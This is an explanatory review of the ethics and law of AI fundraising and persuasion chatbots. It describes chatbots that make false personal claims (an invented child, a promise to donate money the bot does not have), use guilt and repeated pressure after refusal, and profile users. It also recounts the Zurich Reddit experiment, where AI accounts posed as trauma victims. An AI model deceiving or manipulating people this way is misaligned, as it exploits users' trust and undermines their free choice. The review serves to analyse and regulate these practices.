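Shi and colleagues illustrate self-modelling with the line "I will donate $2 myself." A human persuader can keep this promise, but the chatbot Jessie couldn't because it had no money.

The same problem affects any strategy that relies on the persuader's own life or finances. The lines here come from published examples and chats, and the honest versions are invented.

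| Strategy | Line | Why it is false | Possible honest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling | "I will donate $2 myself." | The chatbot has no money | "In an earlier study, four in ten of the people who made this request also gave." |
| Personal story | "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with charity donations" | The chatbot has no brother | The same story, told as a named supporter's and with permission |
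| Reciprocity | "I will match your donation." | The chatbot can't pay | "A sponsor will match your donation," if one has agreed to |
| Claimed similarity | "As a parent myself" | The chatbot has no children | "Parents often ask how the money reaches children," if they do |

A system trained on human chats, or one that retrieves sentences from them, will repeat these falsehoods unless someone removes them. Strategy labels don't help to find them, because a true promise and a false one both count as self-modelling. A language model can also produce such lines without human examples, as in TRIP, where a prompted model claimed to be a parent.

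True stories told in the third person may work less well than false ones told in the first person. In one of the studies of AI fundraisers described earlier, people offered more of their tokens when the story was in the first person. Nobody has compared the two with real money, and a team that did so would have to deceive some of its participants.

A label saying "bot" doesn't solve the problem, because more than a third of the people who saw "Jessie (bot)" still thought they had talked to a human. Even those who knew it was a machine might reasonably have assumed that its developers would pay the promised $2.

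Warmth is a less obvious case. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that rapport-building by an AI system always carries some risk of deception, because expressions of sympathy suggest an inner life the system doesn't have. They rate this risk as intermediate and rate outright deception, including false claims about identity, as the highest. That ordering seems right for donation requests, because "I'm sorry to hear that" is close to a courtesy, while an invented child gives the persuadee a false reason to trust the request.

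### The good cause as a defence

Researchers in this field usually answer ethical objections by pointing to the good cause their work serves. Wang and colleagues quote the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, who defined a persuader as "a good man speaking well", and argue that a good intention must come before any engineering. They chose donations partly because the task benefits children. Shi and colleagues adapt the phrase to "a good chatbot speaking well".

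The defence is incomplete. Wang and colleagues want persuasive systems to benefit the persuadee, but in their task the persuadee pays and the children benefit, though many donors are glad to have given. A good cause addresses only worries about the outcome, because a person who is tricked into doing something worthwhile can still fairly object to being tricked.

How serious that complaint is depends on one's view of manipulation. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. Others think it is usually wrong but not wrong at all in some settings, such as bluffing in a game. Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't even typically bad, since people constantly use small non-rational influences to put each other at ease.

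On the first view, getting medicine to a child could justify a small deception, but only if no honest method would work about as well. The petition experiments and the contest with professional canvassers suggest that an honest method usually would, since chatbots told to share plain facts did well in both. But none of these experiments tested deliberate lies, so it is unknown how much a charity would lose by avoiding them.

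Shi and colleagues' defence requires more than a good cause. They take "speaking well" to include giving accurate information, being transparent and leaving people free to make up their own minds. Jessie didn't meet this standard, because half of the participants saw no label identifying it as a bot, and it could present other people's experiences as its own.

### Guilt and pressure

Guilt appeals were associated with fewer donations in the recorded chats, but fundraisers would have to justify them even if they worked. Wang and colleagues list guilt alongside empathy, anger and storytelling as ordinary forms of emotion appeal. El-Sayed and colleagues classify stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy with a high risk of process harm.

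One way to decide between them is the trickery account, which holds that a guilt trip is wrong because it makes people feel unfitting or excessive guilt. If the guilt is deserved, the objection largely disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people ought to give whenever they can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. If he is right, a persuadee who could easily spare 30 cents has some reason to feel guilty about keeping it. But a persuader rarely knows which persuadees could spare the money. Many were doing small online tasks for low pay, and some wrote that they couldn't afford much. A persuader who asks "Don't you want to help stop that?" treats all of them as indifferent to suffering children.

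A persuader can pressure people without appealing to their emotions. Jessie asked even the people who had agreed to donate, "Any chance you would consider making a greater donation?" Participants could leave only after ten turns or when Jessie closed the conversation, so a person who refused on the third turn had to sit through more appeals.

Fundraisers can reply that everyone expects to be asked more than once, and that saying no to a machine is not very embarrassing. This is somewhat convincing for a second request, but much less so after a clear refusal, since a chatbot never gets tired or feels awkward about continuing. Designers could have the chatbot stop when someone clearly refuses.

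Filtering out appeals to guilt automatically would be harder. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest instructing a model to avoid named manipulative tactics, which is easy but unreliable, or training a classifier to catch them. The classifier would need an agreed definition of guilt induction. The three models used by Petrova and colleagues often differed in which chats they labelled as containing it, so a charity's filter could pass or block the same sentence depending on which model it used.

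### Psychological profiling

Wang and colleagues, who hoped to match strategies to personalities, also said that designers should explain why they are collecting psychological data and analysing people's traits, and should get active consent.

El-Sayed and colleagues put personalisation at the bottom of their risk ranking. Telling a hurried traveller that the train is faster, and an environmentalist that it pollutes less, gives each a reason that matters to them. Fitting arguments to the listener can be part of arguing responsibly. Personalisation becomes dangerous when combined with manipulation, for example if a system identifies anxious people and frightens them.

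The same profile can be used in ways that respect a person and in ways that don't. Wang and colleagues found weak evidence that neurotic people gave more after personal questions. If this pattern is real, a planner trained to maximise donations would use it whether or not doing so respected the person. One practical test is whether the charity would be willing to explain its choice to the donor. It could easily say, "You told us you care about schools, so here is our work on schools," but would find it harder to admit, "You scored high on anxiety, so we asked about your family."

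Consent is harder to obtain when a system infers traits from people's messages, as the personality-aware planner described earlier does. Users don't fill in a form, so they have no natural moment to agree or refuse.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, anyone can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the UK's data regulator treats charity appeals as direct marketing. Both laws give extra protection to information that reveals ethnicity, health, religion or political opinions. In December 2016 the regulator fined the RSPCA and the British Heart Foundation for practices that included screening donors by wealth without properly telling them, and it fined 11 more charities the following year.

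### Inaccurate claims

Even when designers are honest, their systems may persuade people with false claims that nobody intended. In the experiments with elite debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker to compare accurate and inaccurate claims. The two were about equally associated with changes in attitude. People who heard more inaccurate claims were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot.

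Participants hardly noticed the errors. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Mistakes by the fact-checker could have hidden part of the relationship, and these are only associations, since nobody assigned false claims at random. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on persuadees to catch a chatbot's errors.

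The conversations were about UK policy, where ordinary people can't easily check a statistic during a chat. Claims about a charity may be easier to look up, but a donor deciding about 30 cents has little reason to check them. Similarly, raters in the study by Furumai and colleagues found GPT-3.5 more persuasive than PersuaBot, which was more accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that a system's accuracy will depend on whoever builds and deploys it. They also suggest that a chatbot that supplies many true facts could leave people better informed. Some of the AI models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Chatbots should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise have met, which in politics is often misleading too.

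Checking each claim against the charity's website, as PersuaBot does, is a sensible minimum, but it won't catch misleading omissions. A chatbot can quote the share of spending that goes to programmes and leave out a recent scandal, and every sentence will pass the check. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the ways a system can distort a person's choice.

### Should researchers share persuasive transcripts?

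Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 of the almost 19,000 conversations from a study. UK AI Security Institute policy prevents them from sharing the rest with third parties. The stated reasons are that the transcripts often contain personal data and that transcripts marked with their effects could be used to train persuasive models.

The second worry is realistic. Wang and colleagues released all 1,017 of their chats, along with a record of the donations, and other teams have since used them to build many persuasion systems. The newer transcripts would make far better training material, because they include thousands of conversations with a model that beat world-class debaters, and the result of each conversation was measured.

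But the same material would help people who want to detect manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend using passages from highly persuasive conversations to train classifiers that recognise harmful techniques. Secrecy also makes the research harder to check. Hackenburg and colleagues share computed measures such as claim counts, so others can repeat the statistical analysis. Outsiders can't relabel the conversations to find out, for instance, which strategies Claude used when it raised more money than the canvassers.

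A common compromise for sensitive data is to let approved researchers analyse it on a secure computer without taking copies. This would protect the privacy of the donation transcripts and their value for training while allowing an independent check, but the institute would have to change its policy.

### The Reddit experiment

The best-known ethical dispute over AI persuasion concerns a trial on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the trial ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments.

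The accounts falsely claimed human experiences. Besides the supposed rape victim and trauma counsellor mentioned earlier, Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. The researchers also used AI to tailor replies to individual users and, according to 9to5Mac, tried to work out their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

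#### Objections

The researchers told the moderators about the study only after it had ended, and had not asked them or the forum's members for consent. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the two sides then argued for more than a month before the moderators told the members in late April 2025. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and that this team had manipulated members, whereas other studies only observed them. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without unwitting participants.

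According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also complained that the team had switched from arguments based on values, which the ethics commission had authorised, to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum itself. She doubted that people would still trust that they were arguing with each other, and the forum works only if they do.

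#### The researchers' defence

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that people on this forum ask to have their views challenged. A member of the team had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also said a university ethics committee had approved the work and that the work could help online communities protect themselves from malicious uses of AI.

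Some of this is reasonable. Telling users which comments came from an AI would have defeated the purpose, and covert campaigns are a real threat that laboratory studies can't fully reproduce. But researchers can hide the AI and still get consent. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, all participants agreed to take part and none were told whether their partner was a person or a machine. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested that the team could have asked the forum in general terms whether it would accept some deceptive research, without saying when it would happen. The forum might well have refused, but that possibility is a poor reason not to ask.

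The human check is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Whoever read the comment from the supposed rape victim knew it was false and approved it anyway. People who invite strangers to challenge their opinions haven't consented to being lied to about who those strangers are.

The claim of ethical approval also needs qualifying. A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*) that the committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes. Its recommendations weren't legally binding. The press report in the AI Incident Database adds that the committee had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules.

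#### What happened afterwards

The university formally warned the lead researcher. Its ethics commission at first declined to oppose publication because it considered the insights important and the risks, such as trauma, minimal. The moderators feared that publication would encourage more such experiments. The team then decided not to publish, and the university told Research Live that they did so "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The commission plans stricter reviews and more coordination with the communities that researchers want to study.

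Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

In a draft of the results that had already circulated, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, and no user had said they suspected an AI wrote them. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, criticises the team for not accounting for other bots, trolls, deleted posts and the way the forum rewards comments. The deception also weakens the finding. When a comment combines a good argument with a made-up life story, we can't tell which one changed a reader's mind, so the study doesn't show how persuasive an honest AI would have been.

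### Disclosure as a duty

Wang and colleagues say that people should know when a machine is trying to persuade them and be able to contact the humans behind it. The case for this is strong in fundraising, because a person who knows that the persuader is a chatbot can discount its stories, ignore its promises and stop worrying about hurting its feelings. Shi and colleagues found signs that people dislike personal questions from a persuader they know is a bot. The researchers welcome this reaction as protection against abuse.

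The main argument against disclosure is that it might reduce donations. The experiments give no clear evidence that it does, and a charity that relied on concealment would be doing what donors in surveys object to most. Temporary concealment is easier to justify in research, provided that participants consent to the study and learn the truth afterwards.

A notice at the start of a chat may not be enough, because people miss it or later doubt it, and may then ask the chatbot whether it is human. RealityTest, a benchmark published in June 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. For a fundraising chatbot, this matters most when the system has instructions to play a named human character. Its operator should test it with those instructions, since a model may answer honestly under its default settings but stay in character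 under the charity's prompt.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both a ban on manipulation and a duty to disclose. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A donation chatbot would break it only if all of these were true:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision;
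- people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft with almost the same wording, but it required only that harm be "likely". The harm condition excludes most of the cases in this literature. A chatbot that invents a daughter to get 30 cents is deceptive, but losing 30 cents is not a significant harm. A system that used the same trick to take all of a lonely pensioner's savings would be a much clearer breach. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

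The disclosure duty has no such threshold and applies whatever the size or purpose of a request, so it covers even a request for 30 cents. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

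A label like "Jessie (bot)" might satisfy the Act's wording, but an opening sentence such as "I'm an automated assistant working for the charity" would be safer. The duty to disclose falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A charity that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name can also count as the provider. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt from the Act.

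### California's bot law

California's law on bots took effect on 1 July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication and thereby encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Shi and colleagues, writing soon after the law took effect, describe it as requiring disclosure in commercial uses, but the enacted text is narrower than that suggests.

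On a plain reading, the law doesn't cover a chatbot like Jessie, because an ordinary donation is neither a purchase nor a vote. It could apply if the charity's chatbot sold gala tickets or Christmas cards. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show an intent to mislead, which is difficult if the operator merely failed to mention that the fundraiser was a machine.

### Fundraising law in the United States

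Other US rules apply to donation requests from both people and chatbots. Most states require charities to register before they solicit residents, and state attorneys general can act against deceptive appeals. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed a fraud case against fundraisers who had kept 85% of donations while allegedly leading donors to believe that much more than the remaining 15% would go to veterans. A chatbot that misstates how a charity spends its money creates the same kind of legal risk.

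Fraud normally requires knowing that a statement is false, and a charity may not know when its language model has invented something. That excuse would weaken quickly once staff had seen the model make up figures and kept using it.

A state requiring AI fundraisers to identify themselves would have to consider the First Amendment, because US courts treat charity appeals as fully protected speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached charities. But the Court indicated that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. Requiring a brief statement that the fundraiser is an AI looks closer to this than to the rule the Court struck down, though the Court didn't decide that question.

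California requires companies paid to solicit for charities to identify themselves as commercial fundraisers. It is less clear whether a company that sells an AI fundraiser is soliciting donations itself or only supplying software to a charity that does. The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule requires paid telephone fundraisers to promptly name the charity and state the purpose of the call, but it doesn't cover text chats.

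Professional standards go a little further. The Donor Bill of Rights, a voluntary statement by US fundraising associations, entitles donors to know whether the person asking is a volunteer, an employee or a hired solicitor, and to get truthful answers to their questions. None of these categories covers a machine, but a chatbot that claimed to be a volunteer would violate the standard.

### Fundraising rules in the UK

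In England and Wales, the Charities Act 1992 requires professional fundraisers to state which charity will benefit and how they are paid. As in California, a company that sells a chatbot may count as the fundraiser, depending on its contract and who controls the appeals.

The Code of Fundraising Practice, which the Fundraising Regulator reissued in November 2025, deals more directly with strategy. It allows reasonable persuasion but prohibits undue pressure, unreasonable persistence and misleading people, including by exaggeration or omission. It applies to what charities do, so they can't avoid it by using software to talk to donors. Falsely claiming to be a parent would mislead donors, and continuing with a fixed agenda after a clear refusal would probably count as unreasonable persistence. Appeals to guilt are harder to judge. Mentioning one sad fact may be reasonable persuasion, but repeatedly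 accusing donors of indifference puts undue pressure on them.

The regulator can't fine a charity. It relies mainly on investigating complaints and publishing its findings, so enforcement depends on donors noticing that something is wrong. They may well notice pressure, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that they will rarely notice a false claim.
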